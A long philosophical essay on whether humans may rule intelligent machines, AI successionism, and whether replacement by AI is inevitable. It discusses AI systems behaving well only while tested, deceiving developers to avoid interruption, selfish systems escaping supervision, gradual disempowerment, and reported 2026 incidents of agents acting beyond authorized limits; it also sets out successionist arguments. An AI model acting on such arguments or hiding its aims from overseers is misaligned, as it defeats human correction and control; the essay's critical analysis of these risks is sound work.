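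In everyday life, being better at something seldom gives a person the right to give orders. A retired judge who serves on a jury may know more law than the other eleven jurors, but she still has one vote. The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the inference from "she knows best" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. Even if an expert is right about what everyone should do, the others can still ask what gives her authority over them.

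Higher worth does not give authority either. Most people think a human matters more than a dog, but a person may not have a neighbour's dog put down, because that decision belongs to the owner, who is responsible for the dog. A defender of the second step could reply that humanity as a whole has authority over animals and that property law divides this authority among owners. But it is still unclear why higher worth should bring a right to command when it could equally bring a duty to protect.

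The philosopher Joseph Raz made a better case for connecting superior judgement with authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person has legitimate authority over someone who would act better on her own reasons by following that person's instructions than by deciding for herself. A hiker lost in fog should do what the mountain guide tells her, because she wants to get down alive and he knows the path. His authority ends when they reach the valley, and it never extends to choices such as whom she marries, where deciding for herself matters more than deciding correctly.

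This kind of authority exists for the benefit of the person who obeys. People would have such authority over a machine only if obeying them helped the machine act on its own reasons. If machines are not subject to norms, they have no such reasons. A machine might more easily have authority over people. For example, someone with diabetes may do better by following a program's insulin doses than by guessing her own.

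How much people should leave to such programs depends on what a decision is for. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be accurate and may not care who or what makes it. But a defendant loses something when a machine imposes a prison sentence, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. A human judge is a fellow citizen whom people can hold accountable for the decision. So even if a machine had better judgement than any human judge, that alone would not give it the right to sentence anyone.

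### The same rule with a machine on top

In the 1850s Abraham Lincoln wrote a note about arguments for slavery. He reasoned that if a man may enslave others because his skin is lighter than theirs, then the first man he meets with still lighter skin may enslave him. If his greater intellect gives him the right, then the first man he meets who is cleverer may enslave him too. Likewise, anyone who claims authority over machines because people rank higher must accept the authority of a machine that ranks higher than people.

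A defender of human dominance could insist that no machine will ever outrank people, but at best the arguments for that claim hold only for machines that exist now. She could also borrow Rawls's idea that everyone above a minimum has equal standing. But if a machine were above that minimum, neither it nor people would have authority over the other.

The British philosopher Nick Land accepts the result. According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, he holds that superiority comes from struggle in war, markets and evolution, and that it increasingly amounts to intelligence. In his view, nature commands creatures to become more intelligent, and "the penalty for stupidity is death". The essay recounts that Land once called its author a "monkey socialist" for saying that people should make sure the economic system keeps serving human purposes.

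Land derives a command from natural selection only by calling death a penalty. Slow antelopes die more often than fast ones, but they have not disobeyed an order. His rule also gives no reason to side with machines. If people managed to restrain AI, they would have won the struggle, and he could not say the wrong side had won. Palladium objects to a related "double game", in which accelerationists call the outcome inevitable to discourage opponents and then treat the lack of alternatives as a reason to embrace it.

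### What successionists hope for

Successionists usually sound less harsh than Land. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single government or consensus directs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

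None of these claims implies that succession would be good. To argue that it would be, Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". Stars formed from dust, planets from stars, and life arose on planets. Living things copy themselves without understanding their own workings, as parents do when they have a child. Designed minds could understand how they work and change themselves. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this new stage, and that they can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. In an abstract for a talk at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, Sutton moves from prediction to advice in one sentence, calling AI the inevitable next step for the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it.

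Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton also told a conference in 2023 that it is arrogant to assume human goals are the best ones, and that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Sutton thought some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, should be more like citizens than tools. He argued that people with different goals usually manage to live together, and that AI systems might do the same. When the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas criticised the habit of equating intelligence with dominance, Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance.

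Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, requires more of the machines. His essay "A Worthy Successor" describes an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in humanity's place. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton as the guest, Faggella presents his series as a way to work out which futures people should strive for and which they should avoid. He later discussed bad versions of succession with the journalist Robert Wright (2026).

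The idea has some prominent sympathisers. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviews the British cosmologist Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life a "natural and desirable next step" at a party in 2015. One guest's memory of a conversation is weak evidence of what Page believes. The idea also meets resistance among people who discuss it seriously. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, where the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could be "just a tool for us".

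### From a better being to an heir

These writers do not all hold the same view, and none of them sets it out as a formal argument. A reconstruction that covers most of what they say has four premises:

1. Machines could become more capable than people, and their existence could be worth more than ours.
2. The future should go as well as possible, judged without favouring any species.
3. It would go best if such machines were in charge.
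4. Whoever would make the future go best is entitled to take charge of it.

So people should hand the future over to such machines.

According to the fourth premise, superior ability or worth gives a right to inherit. This closely resembles the second step of the argument for human dominance, so someone who believes that humans may rule machines because humans rank higher has already accepted most of the successionist's case and disagrees only about who ranks highest.

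In ordinary cases, the premise that a higher rank gives a right to rule is false. A family with five children might benefit more from a large house than the widow who lives there alone. They may offer to buy it, but they have no right to move in without her consent. Sutton seems to reject the premise too when he tells Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If the people affected have to agree, then the handover is legitimate because they agree, not because the machine is superior.

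Some successionists could drop the word "entitled" and argue instead that people have a duty to bring about the best future. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019) examines a similar argument about people turning themselves into something better. He thinks the only morally compelling reason for becoming posthuman would be that the posthuman condition was better than the present one, and he questions whether that argument works.

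A duty to produce the best future threatens the people who are alive now. Tasioulas raises this problem for the view that the right action is whatever satisfies the most preferences. On that view, if enough Roman spectators enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, their enjoyment outweighs the victims' wish to live. Enough happy machines would likewise outweigh eight billion people. Someone who thinks the Christians had a right not to die for the crowd's pleasure should think the same of people whom machines might displace.

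A newsletter post from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a way to avoid the conflict. It defends handing decisions over to AIs that pursue what is objectively good. One of its replies to the objection that the result might be alien to human values is a deal in which current values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. If this were possible, a successionist could have nearly everything she wanted without displacing anyone, so refusing the deal would be hard to justify.

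The same post rightly points out that human values will change greatly over time anyway, but how they change also matters. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery compares two ways in which chimpanzees might be replaced. They might evolve into something else, as our own ancestors did. Or they might raise llamas for meat, and the llamas might become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She would prefer a future with human descendants even if it developed more slowly and contained less total value. But she accepts that if human extinction were nearly certain, it would be worth trying to build a good successor.

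Sutton would probably call this preference a sense of entitlement, the attitude that those who were here first should always get their way. He is right that arriving first does not give humanity a claim to the whole universe, but people who want to go on living where they already live are not making that claim. A newcomer that demanded their place on the grounds of being cleverer would also be showing a sense of entitlement.

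People might also choose the wrong successor, and if the machines they handed the future to turned out not to be conscious, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists what an AI society would need before the writer could accept it, including consciousness, distinct individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy. Some of these might not appear by themselves. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics, because that would help it make more of them, but it would have no use for music.

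*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of why the idea spreads. AI risk is painful to think about, and believing that replacement would be noble or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well be partly true, but people can also adopt a correct belief because it comforts them, so the four premises still need a separate answer.

### Williams and Singer on taking the human side

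The English philosopher Bernard Williams would have rejected the second premise, which asks people to judge the future without favouring any species. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), he argued that many things are important to human beings but none are important to the universe, which has no point of view. In his view, people who call humanity cosmically insignificant are as confused as those who placed it at the centre of creation, because both assume a cosmic scale of importance.

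Williams was replying to critics of speciesism, a term the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a burn would hurt a pig and a child equally, he thinks ignoring the pig's pain because it is a pig is a prejudice like racism.

Williams thought the comparison failed. Racists seldom give "because he is black" as their whole reason. They usually invent claims about intelligence or character to make the difference seem relevant. But when someone pulls a stranger out of a river, "she's a human being" is a complete explanation, and nobody expects the rescuer to list the stranger's abilities. Williams thought concern for animals was part of a humane outlook, though still a human concern, and he did not conclude that people may treat animals as they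 like.

Williams tested the idea by imagining benevolent, far-sighted aliens who arrive on earth, study human history, and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Even if they were right by their own standards, he thought, the only question for someone still wondering whether to help them would be whose side she was on.

In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer replied that this question is familiar from wars and ethnic conflicts, where the leaders of each side ask it to make doubt look like treason. A German who hid Jews in 1942, for example, was right to ignore it.

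Singer's reply shows that loyalty to a group cannot justify everything done in its name. But in his example the group was attacking people who had done nothing to it, whereas Williams's humans are resisting their own destruction. A person may defend her life without proving that she is worth more than her attacker. It is much harder to call self-defence a prejudice than to call disregard for pigs one.

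Singer's principle does not lead directly to successionism either, because it gives human interests as much weight as anyone else's. It could still favour machines in some cases. Singer thinks that killing is usually worse when the victim has plans for the future, which is one reason he thinks it worse to kill a person than a fish. A conscious machine with plans for the next ten thousand years might then have a stronger claim to survive than a person. A reader commenting on *Alignment and Succession* makes the general point that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that something other than a human being might have more value.

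Williams avoids this by refusing to name such a standard, but his position justifies less than human dominance. A mother may save her own child from a fire before she saves the neighbour's, but this does not give her authority over the neighbour's child. Partiality towards humans can justify putting them first in an emergency and resisting replacement, but not ruling over machines that threaten nobody. An intelligent machine could also have the same kind of loyalty to its own side.

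### Who "we" are

Williams's question and Sutton's talk of offspring both assume that people know who is on their side. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, points out that writers on AI risk often warn that AI may destroy "us" without saying who "we" are. Some define the group at risk very broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined an existential risk partly as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an intelligent AI built on Earth. Toby Ord counts as part of humanity any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to.

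Sauchelli compares two theories of what we are. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, while supporters of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self. If a hospital keeps a patient's body alive after she has permanently lost all memory and experience, she still exists on the first theory but does not on the second. The theories also differ on brain transplants. Many people think they would go with their brain if surgeons moved it into another body, which favours the psychological approach.

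If we are organisms, no computer could be one of us. But a strict version of that view would also exclude some of our descendants. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes future people so much that biologists classify them as a new species, although they still speak some of our languages and enjoy most of our art. Few of us would call that extinction. If we count them as "us" because their minds are like ours, an AI with a similar mind might qualify too. This makes it hard for writers on AI risk to define "us" in a way that includes such descendants but excludes a dangerous AI.

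Sutton thinks AIs could be our offspring too, which would weaken any appeal to ancestry. He is partly right, because people can choose how to regard AIs, just as parents can choose to adopt. But calling a machine a daughter does not make it share human values or memories.

Whether AIs count as "us" also matters less than it seems to. Counting them would change whether humanity could be said to have survived, but it would not save the life of anyone alive today or show that AIs had a right to rule humans. A son who poisons his parents to get their house early is still family. Patel made a similar point when he told Sutton that the Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

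### Human supremacy as a danger to people

Ranking humans above machines may also have bad effects on humans. In *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, Estrada (2020) defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically put human interests before all others. Animal advocates first used the term, deliberately echoing "white supremacy". Both terms refer more to laws and institutions than to personal attitudes.

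Like Ryan in his criticism of human-centred AI, Estrada distrusts policies that promise to put "the human" first. He complains that projects such as France's "AI for Humanity" and the European Union's "HumaneAI" never define who counts as human. Meanwhile, governments and companies use AI in policing, sentencing and lending, often to the disadvantage of people already badly treated. He quotes the philosopher Charles Mills, who observed that for most of history, most human beings have not been socially recognised as persons. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin remarked that when an American magazine told its readers in 1957 that "we" would all have slaves again by 1965, in the form of robots, "we" plainly did not include the descendants of the people Lincoln freed.

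For Estrada, the specific danger is classifying agents by type. If how someone is treated depends on their type, somebody has to decide who belongs to which type, and people near the boundary may be harmed by the decision. A website that admits only verified humans, for example, might lock out a refugee without papers or a man who speaks through a voice synthesiser.

The history is a good reason to watch how officials apply the word "human", but it does not show that every distinction between people and machines is dangerous. Employment law benefits warehouse workers by giving them rights that it does not give to forklifts. A rule that gave rights to anything able to reason well enough would also be dangerous, because it would exclude infants and some disabled adults, whom a rule based on species would include. Estrada's argument works better against ranking than against classification, since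 a law can protect human beings as such without implying that nothing else matters.

### What people and machines would owe each other

An argument from rank is mainly about what the higher party may do. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Livingston and Risse (2019) ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other. Anyone who answers that humans owe machines nothing because machines rank lower will struggle to explain why a machine of higher rank should owe humans anything.

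The duties between people and a machine depend on whether it can feel and whether it answers to norms. If it does neither, it owes nothing and is owed nothing, so any duties belong to the people who made it or use it. If it can suffer but cannot answer to norms, people owe it some protection and it owes them nothing in return, as with adults and babies. Duties can run in both directions only if the machine answers to norms.

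Livingston and Risse draw on both Kant and Hume, whose views lead to different expectations about the last case. For Kant, every rational being must treat every other as an end in itself, so a brilliant machine and people would owe each other the same respect, regardless of who was cleverer. For Hume, reason only serves desires, so an extremely intelligent machine might not care about people at all. Both philosophers could be partly right, because a machine could owe people respect and still not give it. Someone who expects the best from Kant's theory therefore has reason to take precautions in case Hume was right about motives.

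### The responsibility of makers

People do not need to be superior to machines to have good reasons for controlling them. The most familiar reason is that people build them. A company that sells a car with faulty brakes has to recall it, which it could not do without a right to interfere with the car. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues along these lines in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). People design, own and operate robots, so in her view people are responsible for what robots do, and nobody should be able to shift the blame onto a machine. This point about responsibility would hold even if robots ranked as high as people, though Bryson's comparison with slavery gives Estrada grounds for treating her as the leading example of human supremacy.

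Makers' responsibility for a machine allows them to test it, correct its faults and switch it off if it becomes dangerous, and it allows governments to force them to do so. Their control has to fit that responsibility, so human beings in general, most of whom have never built a robot, gain no authority from it. Nor would the responsibility excuse cruelty to a machine that could suffer, just as having made a child does not entitle parents to mistreat her.

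Parents lose their authority as a child becomes able to take responsibility for herself, and the makers of a machine would lose theirs in the same way. Greater intelligence alone would not end that authority, just as an eight-year-old who is better at mathematics than her father still has to go to bed when he tells her to. But makers who kept a machine immature by repeatedly resetting it could not fairly use its immaturity to justify ruling it.

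### The consent of those affected

People usually have a claim to take part in decisions they have to live under. Tasioulas thinks democracy is valuable partly because it often produces better decisions, but also because taking part affirms that citizens are free and equal. A government that secretly put a happiness drug in the water might make its citizens contented, but it would be treating them as containers for happiness. A wise machine that ruled without consulting anybody would treat people in a similar way.

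Consent allows people to refuse machine rule, accept it on conditions, or withdraw their acceptance. It also limits what companies may do to the public with their machines, which matters now because, as Tasioulas complains, a small group of technology companies largely decides the direction of AI research. But it justifies less control over the machines themselves, just as residents can vote to keep a nightclub off their street without becoming its owners.

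People could also consent to give up control. In a poll that Tasioulas mentions, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. A referendum, unlike a poll, might be binding, and would then give the machine some authority within the terms that voters set. Voters would still need a working way to remove it, because they could not withdraw their consent if it controlled the army and the electricity supply. Future generations would need one too, since earlier voters could not consent for them.

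This ground would never disappear completely, because people will always have a claim to a say in how others govern them. But it would change if machines came to have interests of their own, because decisions would then affect them too, and people could no longer decide everything without them.

### Caution while a machine's aims are unknown

A doctor may quarantine a traveller who has been exposed to a deadly virus, because she could harm many people and nobody yet knows whether she is infected. The traveller has done nothing wrong and is worth no less than the people outside.

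People are in a similar position with a powerful AI system whose aims they cannot check. In setting out the case for concern, Sauchelli explains that being very good at achieving goals does not guarantee having harmless ones. A system could therefore become more capable without becoming safer, and people might later be unable to stop a system much more capable than they are. This risk justifies precautions even if the system is probably harmless, and even if it has the same moral standing as a person.

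As a precaution, developers may monitor a system, restrict its access to money, weapons and the internet, and delay its release. Caution favours reversible measures, so pausing a possibly conscious machine would be easier to justify than deleting it. But a hospital's right to lock the traveller's door does not entitle it to make her work in the laundry without pay. Likewise, if a machine turned out to have interests, keeping it under guard for safety would not entitle its owners to all the profits from its work.

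Caution about a machine should end once people can reliably verify its aims, just as quarantine ends when tests come back clear. At present it is hard to say what would count as verification. Good behaviour during a test would not be enough, because a dangerous system might behave well only because it had noticed the test. Those who impose restrictions should therefore say in advance what evidence would lead them to lift each one. Otherwise they could reject every result, and a precaution adopted because people did not know the machine's aims would become a permanent claim to rule.

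## Whether replacement by machines is inevitable

A right to control machines is of little use to people who can no longer control them. Since the nineteenth century, some writers have predicted that machines will take over people's work, their power or even their place on earth, and that nobody will be able to prevent it.

Predictions that machines will replace humans tend to mix three claims. Similarly, someone who says that a valley will flood may mean that the flood is inevitable and nobody can prevent it, or only that it will happen unless engineers repair the dam. She may also think that the valley ought to flood, because a lake would be worth more than the farms. A crack in the dam is good evidence that the valley will flood if nobody acts. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can act in time, and it has no bearing on whether a lake would be better.

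### Butler's letter

The English writer Samuel Butler made one of the earliest predictions of this kind in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He wrote that watches had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he saw the small knob beneath the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ. Early pipes had a broad, flat base there, so that the hot bowl could rest on a table without marking it.

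People were giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people kindly, he thought, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He therefore predicted that people would lose their power but survive.

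Butler wrote that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time", then called for the immediate destruction of every machine. The two statements are consistent if he meant that machines would prevail unless people stopped them, but not if he meant that nothing could stop them. The letter is partly a joke, so he may not have cared whether they were consistent. He also argued that if people found it impossible to destroy the machines, this would prove they were already slaves. But people can depend on something without obeying it, as a city depends on its sewers.

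His account of how machines evolve also leaves people in charge. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the same role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. A better corkscrew spreads because people buy it. Anyone who uses this comparison to argue that replacement is inevitable has to explain why people would lose that choice.

### Natural selection among AI systems

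The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would lose their existence as well as their power. Charles Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) quotes his vision of a world where the human race "has been swept away by a tide of cultural change". Moravec suggested that individuals could escape by copying the pattern of their minds into machines. But he admitted that the copies would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to match their competitors, until their old memories and interests ended up in an archive, and that competition would eventually eliminate these survivors too.

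In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explains how such competition might work. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and some kinds leave more copies than others. AI systems could meet all three, since companies would use a variety of systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. AI generations might also take minutes, compared with decades for humans.

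In an example adapted from his, two companies each let an AI system run their advertising. One tells its system never to break the law, while the other only tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Other companies copy it, and dishonest systems spread even though nobody wanted them. After months without a visible mistake, managers stop checking the systems' work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

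Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way selfish, a term that need not imply a motive. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, an AI system behaves selfishly if it helps people develop a more intelligent system that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

He presents his story as speculative and proposes ways to prevent it, such as designing AI systems' motives carefully, constraining what they can do and setting up institutions that encourage cooperation. He therefore claims that selfish AI is likely to prevail unless people intervene.

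### Breeding machines

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that people can breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions, but a breeder who never breeds from a dog that bites will end up with gentle dogs. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when no one directs it. In AI development, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so domestication is the better comparison. Companies also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign products from scratch, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents.

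Competition between companies need not make their products less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which had exposed failures in its security. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, since it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although their ignorance did cause accidents, such as poisonous potatoes.

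A farmer stops growing a poisonous variety of potato when people who eat it fall ill, but developers might not know that an AI system is dangerous, because it could behave well only until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it was already somewhat selfish, so the objection assumes what natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but a system might also deceive its developers to finish a task they would otherwise interrupt. Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so they have answered only one of the reasons for expecting dangerous AI. They also agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

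Machines could replace people without being selfish. Farmers replaced horses with tractors because tractors did more work for less money. Employers could replace their staff with AI systems for the same reason, even if those systems are honest and thoroughly tested, and therefore domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Domestication may protect people from machines that would seize power, but it does not protect their jobs.

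### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) compares it to a rocket that launches another rocket. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This proviso left open whether people would stay in charge of such machines.

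Self-improvement does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers' work by 10 points on some scale, and each later gain is half as large as the one before. The gains will never total more than 20 points. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the one before, progress keeps accelerating. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and Good's argument does not show which.

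El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had ever observed such an explosion. Attempts to make AI systems improve themselves had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled. Human researchers had devised every major advance in AI design since 2023. Performance had risen smoothly as companies added computing power. Annual spending on research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

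The MMLU figures were weak evidence from the start, because scores cannot exceed 100%. A pupil whose marks rise from 50% to 90% cannot gain another 40 points, however much she learns.

Events in 2026 have weakened other parts of El Louadi's case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is now hard to maintain, as El Louadi did, that current models are narrow, or to explain improvements in AI without including the models'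 own contribution.

His central claim, that no AI system has shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement, has held up better. The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for its ratings. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

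Broader measures of progress are also inconclusive. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Progress had accelerated before El Louadi wrote, though not necessarily because machines were improving themselves. Epoch's figures from September 2026 show that the score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If machines were already speeding up their own development, that rate should be climbing. It may still climb, because research that Claude led in August could take months to affect a released model. El Louadi accepted that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

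### Competition

The argument from competition does not require selfish machines or an intelligence explosion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence through a long series of decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need them. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so people mostly produce things for other people.

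If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn less and strikes would achieve little. A government that taxed AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues speak of relative disempowerment when people remain well off but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Machines would first take over people's roles, then their power, and in the worst case people might die out.

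Anyone who resists replacement by machines is at a disadvantage. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival that leaves decisions to AI, and it may go out of business. Expecting replacement makes it even harder to resist. A student who believes that AI will soon translate better than she ever could may decide against spending four years learning Japanese, leaving fewer human translators for companies to hire.

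El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe the same pressure on AI developers. They argue that Meta would continue if Microsoft stopped, and that China would not slow down if the United States did. More than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023, but the industry carried on. They also cite Gabor's law, which holds that people end up making whatever is technically possible. It is hard to test because it has no deadline, but there is some evidence against it. Scientists have cloned monkeys, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human baby. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane say only that the race "seems irreversible", and they add that politics and regulation also shape technical progress.

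Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, predicts more firmly that AI development "will not be dismissed or halted". He compares technology to a ball falling through a Galton board, where rows of pins knock it left or right while gravity pulls it down. Gravity stands for a society's moral, economic and political assumptions, which people can change, so the comparison is less fatalistic than it sounds. He also writes that there are "no taboos when it comes to economic opportunities", but many countries now forbid child labour, which factory owners there once profited from.

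Amigud does not expect machines to take power. He doubts that AI will ever outgrow human control in the way Good's successors imagine, and thinks technology will always serve somebody's interests. He expects machines to keep taking people's jobs while other people own the machines. So even if he is right that nobody will halt AI development, it does not follow that machines will replace people as rulers or as a species.

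Rules also limit how companies compete. An airline could save money by putting one pilot in the cockpit, but regulators require two, so paying for the second doesn't put any airline at a disadvantage. A similar rule for AI would need to cover competitors in other countries, and companies that profit from replacing people would lobby against it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is a good reason to look for one, but it does not prove that none could work.

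### How fast machines could take over an activity

A small model shows how much depends on the rate of change. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose machines translate 1 of every 100 documents and people translate the other 99. The machines' odds against people, meaning the amount they translate divided by the amount people translate, are then 1/99. If those odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each year, then after *t* years they will be:

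odds = (1/99) × 1.1^*t*

Machines do half the work when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.1^*t* = 99. Taking logarithms gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years. The change is easy to overlook at first because machines do only about 6% of the work after 20 years, but they do 31% after 40 and 75% after 60.

Small differences in the yearly factor have a large effect:

| Yearly growth factor of the odds | Years until machines do half the work |
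|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 48 |
| 1.05 | 94 |
| 1.01 | 462 |
| 1 | never |

If the factor falls below 1, machines lose ground. Anyone who says they must eventually win assumes the factor will stay far enough above 1 for long enough.

The factor depends on people's decisions as well as on how good and how cheap the machines are. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers but face few comparable costs for AI. If a government changed this, the factor would fall even if the machines stayed just as good. A court could accept only translations signed by a person who is liable for mistakes. Customers may also prefer humans. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for decades, but people still pay to watch human champions.

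Researchers influence whether AI replaces people by choosing what to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which Kulveit also co-wrote, criticizes judging AI systems by whether they outperform people at separate tasks without human help. Such tests give developers a reason to build replacements. If the tests measured how accurately doctors diagnosed patients with a system's help, developers would have a reason to build good assistants.

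The model describes shares of work, not amounts. If demand for translation quadrupled by the time machines did half the work, people would be translating about twice as many documents as before, so they would keep their jobs even though their share of the work had fallen.

The model also keeps the factor constant, which may be too optimistic. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose income and political influence as machines take over more of the economy, so they become less able to change the taxes and laws that affect the factor. A society might find it fairly easy to bring the factor down to 1 when machines do 6% of the work, and impossible when they do 75%. Early decisions would then matter more than late ones, but replacement would be inevitable only if the early decisions had already gone wrong and nobody could reverse them.

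### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at leading companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, and the companies had to decide whether to slow down. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

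OpenAI went further after another incident in September. It paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, September 2026). It also dropped the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

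On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

These events show that a company in a race can stop. OpenAI gave up a product launch while its rivals were still releasing models. But they do not show that the whole industry can slow down for long. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it had restarted its largest training run. Anthropic launched a new model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared, and Google announced one at the end of the month. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards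 were inadequate, as the argument from competition would lead one to expect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Governments have done little to change those incentives. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. In early October the New York City Council heard testimony on AI risk from the companies and from employees who had recently left them. None of these steps limits how quickly companies may develop new systems.

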